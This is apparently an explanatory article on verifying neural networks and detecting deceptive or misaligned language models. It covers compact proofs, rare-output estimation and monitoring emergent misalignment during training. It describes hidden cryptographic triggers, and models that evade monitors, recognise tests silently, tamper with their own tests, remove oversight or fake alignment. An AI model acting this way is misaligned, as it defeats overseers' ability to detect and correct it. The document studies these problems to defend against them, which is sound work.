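Some networks would be hard to check even for someone who understood every part. Simple arrangements of neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not", so one can build a network with an output neuron that becomes active exactly when its inputs satisfy a given logical formula. Finding out whether any input can activate that neuron then means finding out whether the formula can ever be true. Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for every formula. Even a small network can be hard to check, because the number of possible combinations of input values doubles with every input added.

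Cryptography provides a more deliberate way to hide a behaviour. A network could scramble each input with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, compare the result with a stored value, and misbehave only when the two match. An inspector might notice the comparison but could not feasibly find the input that triggers the misbehaviour.

These examples show that no efficient method can be expected to work on every possible network. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to search, since gradient descent may never produce anything like a cryptographic lock. Hubinger similarly says that, to succeed, the tools need to work only on models that normal training would produce, and that developers may choose architectures that are easier to inspect.

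The allowance doesn't cover a model that someone has tampered with, because that person can choose a construction because it is hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models to fool the investigators, which was closer to this situation than to an accident of training. An auditor who wants to rule out sabotage therefore needs a search that can find something deliberately hidden, even if ordinary training never produces anything so hard to find.

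## Can a claim about the whole model be proved or estimated?

A claim about a model's outputs covers every part of the model that affects them, including parts nobody has identified, while a search through the parts can miss one that matters. For example, a researcher might prove that a model gets at least 95% of its inputs right, or estimate that it gives a forbidden answer once in a billion inputs. To make such a claim, the researcher has to choose a set of inputs, say how likely each one is, and define which outputs count as right or forbidden. Running the model on every input would then show whether the claim is true, but a language model has far too many possible inputs. An explanation of its components might make most of those runs unnecessary.

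### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on transformers small enough to check by brute force. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights, and has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task called Max-of-K with K = 4. There are $64^4$ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 models from different random seeds, which averaged 99.92% accuracy over all inputs.

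The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to into the output, so the largest number usually gets the highest logit. The hardest inputs are those like (24, 24, 25, 24), where the 25 receives only about 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers has little effect, as does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

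This explanation is not yet a proof, because the effects it ignores might sometimes add up to a wrong answer. The proof combines a computer program, which calculates a number $b$ from a model's weights, with a mathematical argument that for any weights whatever,

$$b\le\text{the model's average accuracy}.$$

Since the argument holds for any weights, a mistaken explanation can make the bound too low to be useful, but it can't make the bound false. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by counting the arithmetic operations the program performs.

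The longest proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. In the input (10, 3, 25, 7), the 10 and the 3 may both pull the answer away from 25, but together they do no more harm than two copies of the worse one. So if the model is right on (10, 10, 25, 7), (3, 3, 25, 7) and the other simplified versions of this input, it must also be right on the original. The program needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

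Gross and colleagues used more of the explanation to bring the computation below cubic growth. Because attention depends mainly on a number's size, the program can group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the input contains the most harmful one. Some versions also replace the table of attention scores with its dominant pattern and a bound on the remaining error.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy |
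|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

Minimising the terms of a sum separately often gives a loose lower bound, which the averaging trick can tighten. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that depend on the same number $y$. The first term is 0 when $y=1$ and 10 when $y=2$, and the second is 10 when $y=1$ and 0 when $y=2$. The sum is always 10, but minimising each term separately gives a bound of 0, because it uses a different $y$ for each. Moving the average effect of $y$ from one term to the other before minimising raises the bound to 10. Knowing where this will help requires knowing which parts of the model vary with which inputs.

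Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies, including 100 variants of the sub-cubic kind. They also applied their strategies to 604 other models that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, running every input would take about a billion trillion times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

The bounds from shorter proofs were generally lower. But among sub-cubic proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely. One can therefore use a proof's length and its bound together to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. The test is stricter than a faithfulness score based on average outputs, because a proof must account for the worst values the unexplained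 parts could take.

### Small errors that add up

This strictness is also the method's main weakness. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, each with one dominant pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. Approximating the finished table works well. It would take less computation to approximate each matrix separately, but the proof would then have to cover every way the remainders might combine. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound on accuracy useless.

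In a simpler case, suppose there are a hundred errors, each +1 or −1. They could add up to 100, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 10 in size. Proving that the total is small requires showing that the signs don't line up. Multiplying out the transformer's matrices would show this, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Larger models have many more layers in which errors could build up, so better explanations of individual components might not be enough to make proofs practical.

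The work also leaves out much of an ordinary transformer, including MLPs. Even in these models, the researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They think scaling up is difficult mostly because it is hard to understand large models well enough.

### What a bound on the average leaves open

A lower bound of 95.3% on accuracy covers the whole model but still allows wrong answers on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. If someone had trained the model to fail on a single secret sequence, its accuracy would fall by 0.000006 percentage points. A bound on average accuracy would have to exceed 99.999994% to rule this out.

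The cubic program calculates an average and also identifies particular inputs on which the model must be right. With four numbers, one could run the model on the remaining inputs, but with 20, a bound of 88.4% leaves about $1.5\times10^{35}$ inputs unchecked, and a secret sequence could be among them.

### Guarantees for every input in a region

A proof can also cover every input in a small region instead of an average over all inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in networks that process images. They start with a few chosen images $x_j$ and search for a circuit that satisfies

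$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{whenever}\quad\lVert z-x_j\rVert\le\epsilon .$$

Here $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ is the circuit with everything outside it held at constant values. The formula means that for every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of a chosen one, including untested images, the two outputs differ by at most $\delta$. To check this, the researchers join a copy of the circuit to the full network, giving both the same image, and run an existing verification program on the combined network. The program calculates limits on the outputs throughout the region.

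Hadad and colleagues offer a second guarantee, which covers patching. It applies to a fixed image and to any values that images in a chosen region could produce in the parts outside the circuit. This addresses the complaint that a faithfulness score depends on which replacement values the researchers chose. They also report that circuits found by ordinary sampling can lose faithfulness under even tiny changes to the image.

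A circuit can be "minimal" in several senses. Suppose three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, where each $x$ is 0 or 1, and the network combines them with exclusive-or. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is $x_2$. Removing any one component changes the result, so the circuit passes a test that removes components one at a time. But removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a single component that still gives $x_2$. Stronger guarantees of minimality rule out such cases but take more computation to establish.

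The guarantee doesn't cover images outside the chosen regions. It also concerns only whether the circuit matches the network, so a perfectly faithful circuit will misclassify any image the network misclassifies. For language models, it isn't obvious which regions would be useful. A small region around a sentence's internal representation may contain no other sentence, and a hidden trigger could be in text nothing like the chosen examples.

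### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on AI safety theory, proposes giving up certainty. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study arguments that estimate a quantity without proving anything about it. Their starting point is that, if nobody has given a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are correlated, one should estimate

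$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Suppose a model does something harmful only when two neurons are active together, and each is active on 1 input in 1,000. If we assume the neurons are independent, we estimate that both are active on 1 input in a million. Suppose we then learn that they respond to overlapping features, and that the second is active on half of the inputs that activate the first. The estimate rises to 1 in 2,000. The first estimate was 500 times too low, but it was reasonable given what was known at the time.

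The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of estimating that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. Finding a pattern in the digits would change the estimate, whereas a correct proof stays correct whatever is found later. One would treat the hundred small errors the same way, assuming that their signs are random until there is evidence that they line up. Gross and colleagues suggest such arguments as a possible way around the errors that undermined their shortest proofs.

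It is hard to decide which corrections to an estimate to accept. Someone could make a dangerous model look safe, without saying anything false, by mentioning only the correlations that lower the estimate. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a general procedure could accept sound arguments without being misled by spurious ones, and leave this as their main open problem. The Alignment Research Center hopes to get reliable estimates by searching thoroughly for structure in the model. The estimates would then depend on the quality of the search, and failing to find structure doesn't show that there is none.

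### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimates of this kind on language models with one, two and four layers. They generated inputs by drawing each token independently from a simple distribution, such as the tokens of Python code or of Spanish text, and estimated how often a particular token would get the highest logit. They chose tokens that did so between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured the true frequencies by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would usually miss the event entirely.

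Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which looks for the event where it is more common. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an input and $q(x)$ its probability under a new distribution that favours the target token $t$, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

The last factor is 1 when the model $M$ outputs $t$ and 0 otherwise. An input that the new distribution makes 1,000 times more likely counts a thousandth as much. One method chooses each token separately, using gradients to find those that raise the target's logit. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, which lets it find combinations of tokens that raise the logit together.

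The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. One records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses a bell curve to estimate how often the target's logit would be the highest. The more elaborate method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each final activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It assumes the two parts are independent and combines every first part with every remainder. With 65,536 real activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many would produce the target.

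Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which clearly beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same well-chosen guess for every token. Of the importance sampling methods, the one that treats tokens separately did better on the smaller models, while the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the event, so it can fail completely when they are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen result, but treating the result as random gives a sensible probability of $2^{-256}$. For this reason, they remain interested in methods like QLD, even though these did worse in their tests.

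They suggest a way to look for a model that behaves well only during testing. The method would estimate the probability of a catastrophe over a distribution broad enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could meet in use. The definition of a catastrophe would have to exclude anything the model could do by accident. The method would also have to distinguish an extremely small probability from zero, which is far beyond what these experiments tested.

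### How the comparison depends on the scoring

The ranking of the methods depends partly on how one scores them. Wu and Hilton used a score based on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This asymmetry may suit safety work, where missing a danger is often worse than a false alarm. But the formula is undefined for an estimate of zero, which several methods often gave, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

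Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They introduce a score that can handle estimates of zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When they scored the unadjusted estimates on the same models, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. QLD's two parts are uncorrelated by construction, but they aren't necessarily independent.

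Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion is about as likely as 30 successive steps that each have a probability of one half. The method starts with artificial activations typical of ordinary inputs, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them slightly and repeats. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, it beat QLD in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it usually overestimated.

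The new method relies on a simplified distribution of activations that ignores some of the ways they vary together, and it may count activations that no real text could produce. Parulekar and Liu describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not a certificate of safety. Even the reference values are uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

### Reading an average from the weights

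More recently, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs better than random sampling does. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the Center's conjecture that anything one can estimate by sampling can be estimated at least as well by using the network's structure.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random, untrained weights over random inputs, without running the networks, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. For example, for a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a formula gives the average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399, when the input follows a standard bell curve. Averaging 10,000 samples instead would typically give an error of about 0.006.

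For a whole network, the calculation goes one layer at a time. It tracks each neuron's average activation and how pairs of neurons vary together, and works out how each layer's weights and ReLUs change these quantities. It can be made more accurate by also tracking higher-order terms, which describe how the activations depart from a bell curve. In wide random networks, the terms it leaves out are small on average, so omitting them adds little error.

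For a network of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that, when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, their best method reaches error $\varepsilon$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. With four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was greater for rare events, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports errors below 30% in some cases for events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure with similar computation. However, the method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for real hardware.

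The method doesn't yet apply to trained networks. Training can make a few of the ignored terms important, and the calculation would need information about which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center hopes to supply this information as "advice" updated after every training step, and expects this to be much harder than obtaining the result for random networks. If this worked, developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that never occurs in the training data. Even for random networks, the Center has not matched sampling when depth grows in proportion to width.

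It is also unclear what the advice should contain. An explanation chosen to account for the training loss need not include a harmful behaviour that never appears in training, because that behaviour doesn't affect the loss. An explanation that covered every detail of the model would be far too large. The advice would have to include the hidden behaviour while leaving out irrelevant details, and nobody has shown how to do this in a large trained model. The Center's executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

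### Proof, estimate and sampling compared

| Method | How it treats what nobody has explained | Result | Largest models in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | Assumes the worst | A certain lower bound on average accuracy | Transformers with one layer and one head |
| Verified circuit | Allows for every possibility in a region | A certain limit on how far circuit and network differ | Image networks commonly used to test verification programs |
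| Heuristic estimate | Assumes independence or a simple distribution | An estimate that new evidence can overturn | Four-layer language models; random MLPs with four hidden layers |
| Sampling | Runs the model, so needs no explanation | An estimate with a known statistical error | Any model that one can run often enough |

Sampling is the only one of these methods that works on the largest language models, but it quickly becomes impractical for rare events. If a model shows no failures in $N$ independent runs, its failure rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion at this confidence level therefore takes about 3 billion runs. Importance sampling can greatly reduce this number when it finds inputs that cause failures, but an estimate of zero may only mean that it found none.

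A proof or estimate about average behaviour applies only to the chosen distribution of inputs. For example, a proof that a model is right on 99% of random sequences does not guarantee that accuracy on sequences an attacker chooses.

Harmful advice and faulty code, like deception, can be hard to define precisely enough to measure. Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model as the judge, for instance by counting a program as faulty if GPT-4 labels it as buggy. Sampling would then only require running the judge as well. A proof or a heuristic estimate based on the models' internals would have to cover the judge too, which may be much larger than the model under study.

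## Can watching training rule out what inspection of the finished model would miss?

The searches, proofs and estimates described so far all start from a finished model. If the model hides its aims, inspecting it then may be too late. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger suspects that the only way to understand such a model is to understand how training produced it, because tools that follow training closely enough might show the model planning how to evade them. Developers could then claim, of the whole model, that no such plan formed at any step of training.

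### Tools for models that hide

Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it looks well-behaved because it is playing along with its training. To count as deceptive, a model must act on some understanding of the training process and how to manipulate it, so the ability to lie isn't enough.

He also asks whether a tool is robust to training. Suppose a tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, and developers then train the model until the tool reports that it doesn't. If the tool is robust, the model has stopped caring about gold coins, but otherwise it may care about them as much as before.

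His first two levels cover chosen parts, in the finished model and in training. The other six demand more:

| Level | What the tools let developers do | Must work on deceptive models | Must be robust to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Train chosen parts to have a given property | No | Yes |
| 4 | Check a finished model for a property anywhere in it | No | No |
| 5 | Explain how such a property developed in training | No | No |
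| 6 | Train the whole model to have or lack such a property | No | Yes |
| 7 | Detect deception and follow its development | Yes | No |
| 8 | Train deception away | Yes | Yes |

Hubinger expects level 7 to be harder than level 6 because the tools have to withstand a model that may be as clever as a person. Level 6 tools have to withstand gradient descent, which takes small steps that researchers could follow with level 5 tools. He concedes that gradient descent has more direct access to the model's internals and usually uses far more computation. But he guesses that people could learn to fool any lie detector that present-day neuroscience could build, perhaps just by reasoning about how it works, and a model may have more control over its own thinking than a person does.

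Level 6 offers a way round this problem that Hubinger calls precursor checking. Developers look for something a model must have before it can be deceptive, rather than for deception itself, and train the model not to have it. For example, they might stop a model from planning far ahead, in the hope that this rules out deception. If they succeed throughout training, their tools never have to work on a deceptive model.

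### Four premises

Hubinger gives the argument in a few sentences. Whether the precursor is the plan itself or something the plan requires, the argument needs four premises:

1. Deception can't develop without the precursor.
2. The detector finds the precursor before the model can evade detection.
3. The interval between checks is shorter than the time for which the precursor is visible.
4. The precursor doesn't develop so slowly, or across so many parts of the model, that every check misses it.

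If all four hold and no check finds the precursor, the model is not deceptive. In practice, each premise is uncertain. Suppose the precursor is visible for $w$ steps and developers check every $\Delta$ steps, where $\Delta$ is at least $w$. If deception develops, the probability that they catch it in time is about

$$a\cdot\frac{w}{\Delta}\cdot s,$$

where $a$ is the probability that it develops by way of the precursor, and $s$ is the sensitivity of a check made in time. With $a=0.9$, $s=0.8$ and a window of 50 steps, checking every 100 steps catches 36% of cases. Checking every 50 steps catches 72%. More frequent checks give the detector further chances, but it may fail for the same reason each time.

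The closest experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) on one narrow kind of bad example makes a language model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humanity. This case is easier than Hubinger's because researchers know what to look for and have questions that bring it out.

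### Finding a necessary precursor

Hubinger warns that precursor checking fails if a model can develop the bad behaviour without the precursor. His own example may have this flaw, because he says in a footnote that a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with future versions of itself and so act much like one that plans far ahead.

A useful precursor must also be something that ordinary models lack. A model has to distinguish tests from real use to behave well only during tests, so this ability, called evaluation awareness, looks like a precursor of that kind of deception. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of it in all six open models it examined (7 to 49 billion parameters), so finding such signs can't show which models are deceptive. Linear probes on the models' activations separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7,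 meaning that a probe given one prompt of each kind would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time.

Researchers could instead look for models that recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to omit this recognition from its written reasoning but add a marker to its answer, so that the researchers knew when it had occurred. Even in this simplified setting, interpretability methods did not reliably detect the recognition from activations.

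Emergent misalignment raises a similar problem. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Artificially amplifying a single feature made an aligned model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers. According to a leading explanation, models acquire such features during pre-training, the first stage, in which they learn from general text. If so, monitoring fine-tuning would show an existing feature growing stronger, and developers would have to decide how much strengthening is too much.

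Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could even partly predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from activations recorded before it. They, too, were predicting a known kind of misbehaviour.

### Do internal signs come first?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, then amplified or suppressed them to see which ones controlled the misbehaviour. The feature with the strongest control, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

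They then fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They propose using such features as an early warning. But they compared finished fine-tuning runs, so the result shows that the feature rises at a lower share of bad data than the misbehaviour does, not that it rises at an earlier training step.

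Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also varied the share of harmful medical advice in the training data. In a model that reasons before answering, internal measurements shifted steadily as that share grew, but the answers barely changed until it reached 90%. With the reasoning switched off, the answers shifted steadily too. The internal measurements thus detected a change that the usual test missed, although testing the answers without reasoning would also have found it. As far as Kaplan could tell, the model wasn't deliberately hiding anything, because its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers.

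Other monitors use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the average difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Chen and co-authors used these vectors to monitor changes in character during fine-tuning and to predict such changes from the training data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a description of the trait in words. This makes it easy to apply, but only to traits someone has thought of.

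Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested the timing directly. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find a direction for each, they gave the model instructions that expressed the trait and instructions that contradicted it. For trait $t$, the direction and the model's movement along it by checkpoint $k$ are

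$$\mathbf d_t=\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf h}^{-}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf h}^{-}\rVert},\qquad \Delta s_t^{(k)}=\big(\bar{\mathbf h}^{(k)}-\bar{\mathbf h}^{(0)}\big)\cdot\mathbf d_t .$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf h}^{+}$ and $\bar{\mathbf h}^{-}$ are the average activations under the two sets of instructions, and $\bar{\mathbf h}^{(k)}$ is the average over 115 neutral prompts at checkpoint $k$. Nghiem and colleagues took these measurements every 10 steps and trained a statistical model to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the true rate was above 6%.

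In tests on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using held-out fine-tuning datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor based on a single "evil" persona vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones.

The seven-trait monitor gave its first alarm before the misbehaviour crossed the threshold in four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a lightweight way to decide when to run full behavioural tests, and don't claim that it gives consistent advance warning. They trained it to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, which did little to make it fire sooner. Hubinger's argument requires a detector that gives advance warning.

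The monitor also depended on known examples of harm. When the researchers left three harmful-advice datasets out of its calibration data, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Removing a fourth dataset, on extreme sports, raised the miss rate to 68%.

### How often must developers check?

An abrupt change inside a model during training could warn researchers of misbehaviour even if they didn't know what kind to expect. In a 2025 study of emergent misalignment, Edward Turner and co-authors fine-tuned only a rank-1 adapter, a tiny addition to the model's weights, and found such a change, a sharp transition between the aligned and misaligned states. They were studying a known misbehaviour, but researchers can measure a change in the direction of training without specifying any trait.

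Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with a 14-billion-parameter model and risky financial advice. If $v_t$ is the adapter's weight vector at step $t$, they measured the turn in its path by

$$\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\big),$$

which is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back. They trained the model first on risky advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, and the measure spiked at about step 200 of the first phase. But the spike didn't coincide with a change in behaviour, and nothing similar appeared in the later phases. The comparison is imperfect, because they set the spike from runs with one small adapter beside misalignment scores from runs with larger adapters throughout the model. Still, their results give little reason to rely on such spikes as alarms.

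Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used behavioural tests to find when misalignment appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two random seeds each, and saved checkpoints every five steps. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Where misalignment appeared, the last safe checkpoint already had 93% of the coding skill on average.

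The model had thus mostly learned the task before it became misaligned, but learning the task is a poor warning sign because the models that stayed aligned were trained on it too. The timing also varied between seeds, with the last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B at step 24 for one seed and step 12 for the other. In a run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment held until step 8 and then fell sharply. Someone who checked only at the beginning and end of these short runs would have missed how the misalignment developed.

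The right interval between checks also depends on the training method. In the monitoring experiments, activations drifted for about 60 steps when the researchers trained adapters. When they updated all the weights, the drift was complete by step 10, the first check after training began. In those full-weight runs, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints because its threshold came from the adapter runs.

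The measured start of misbehaviour also depends on the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate varies with the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that a low overall rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours. A lenient test can therefore make an internal signal look early because it registers the misbehaviour late. The monitoring results are fairly robust to this problem, since a second AI judge agreed with the first about which of the 36 test runs were dangerous.

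Outsiders can rarely choose the interval. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) say in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most independent evaluators have tested models through an external interface before release. They recommend giving evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, including to check a model's alignment throughout its development.

### Slow routes and late starts

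A property may grow gradually even when the behaviour under study shows no sudden change. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how training scores its work. By the end of training, their model, from OpenAI's o3-mini family, tampered with the tests for its code about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but on other tests it became more likely during training to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety oversight. Both tendencies decreased in a comparison model trained with a stricter grader.

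They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. It scored 0% on the main test too, but the toxic persona feature became more active, so a feature chosen to detect one kind of misbehaviour responded to a somewhat different kind. To test further how much they needed to know in advance, they ranked features without using the misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but deciding which of those features mattered required a known misbehaviour. They acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case because the misbehaviour was already known and easy to reproduce.

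In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a case closer to Hubinger's concern. As Kaplan summarises it, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became misaligned on six evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned. Between 40% and 80% of its misaligned responses combined misaligned reasoning with an acceptable final answer. Further safety training with chat prompts made the model look aligned in chat evaluations, but it remained misaligned when acting as an agent. Chat evaluations alone would have revealed the problem before that safety training but not afterwards. This supports checking throughout training, although the evaluations again tested for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers had chosen in advance.

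Watching can also start too late. Nghiem and colleagues found that a monitor calibrated on aligned models failed on runs that started from misaligned ones, and recalibrating it didn't make it reliable. If the precursor forms during pre-training, a monitor that starts at fine-tuning has no clean starting point to compare with. Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that distillation can also pass misalignment from one model to another, so the second model might acquire the result of a plan that formed in a different training run.

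A precursor scattered across the model is even harder to detect. A fixed set of directions can combine many small changes if they all point the same way, but it misses changes along directions outside the set. Averaging over neutral prompts could also miss a change that appears only in rare situations. Nghiem and colleagues say their tests don't cover deliberately hidden backdoors or models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

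### Two objections to Hubinger's tree

One reader of Hubinger's post accepted that seeing the plan form would be enough to catch a deceptive model, but saw no argument that it was the only way. Inspecting the finished model might also work. Another reader suggested that a search of the whole model, which doesn't require watching training, might begin by finding parts of the network that communicate with the rest only through a narrow channel, so that one can rule out every other interaction. If such a method worked on deceptive models, Hubinger's tree would need a separate level for it.

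The second reader also doubted that understanding training would do much to make tools robust to training. Hubinger thinks it would, because someone who knows why gradient descent changed a weight can tell whether the change made the model more transparent or exploited a flaw in the tool. The reader expected robustness to require a fundamentally different approach.

Precursor checking depends on this dispute because developers have to prevent the precursor as well as detect it. Training against a detector can weaken the detector, and *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment returned with longer training even while the features linked to it were still constrained. Developers who use the detector only for monitoring avoid some of this risk, but they still have to respond to an alarm. Hubinger says that if they change the training process and the alarm stops, they have no reason to believe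 the deception is gone rather than just undetectable, unless their tools are robust to training.
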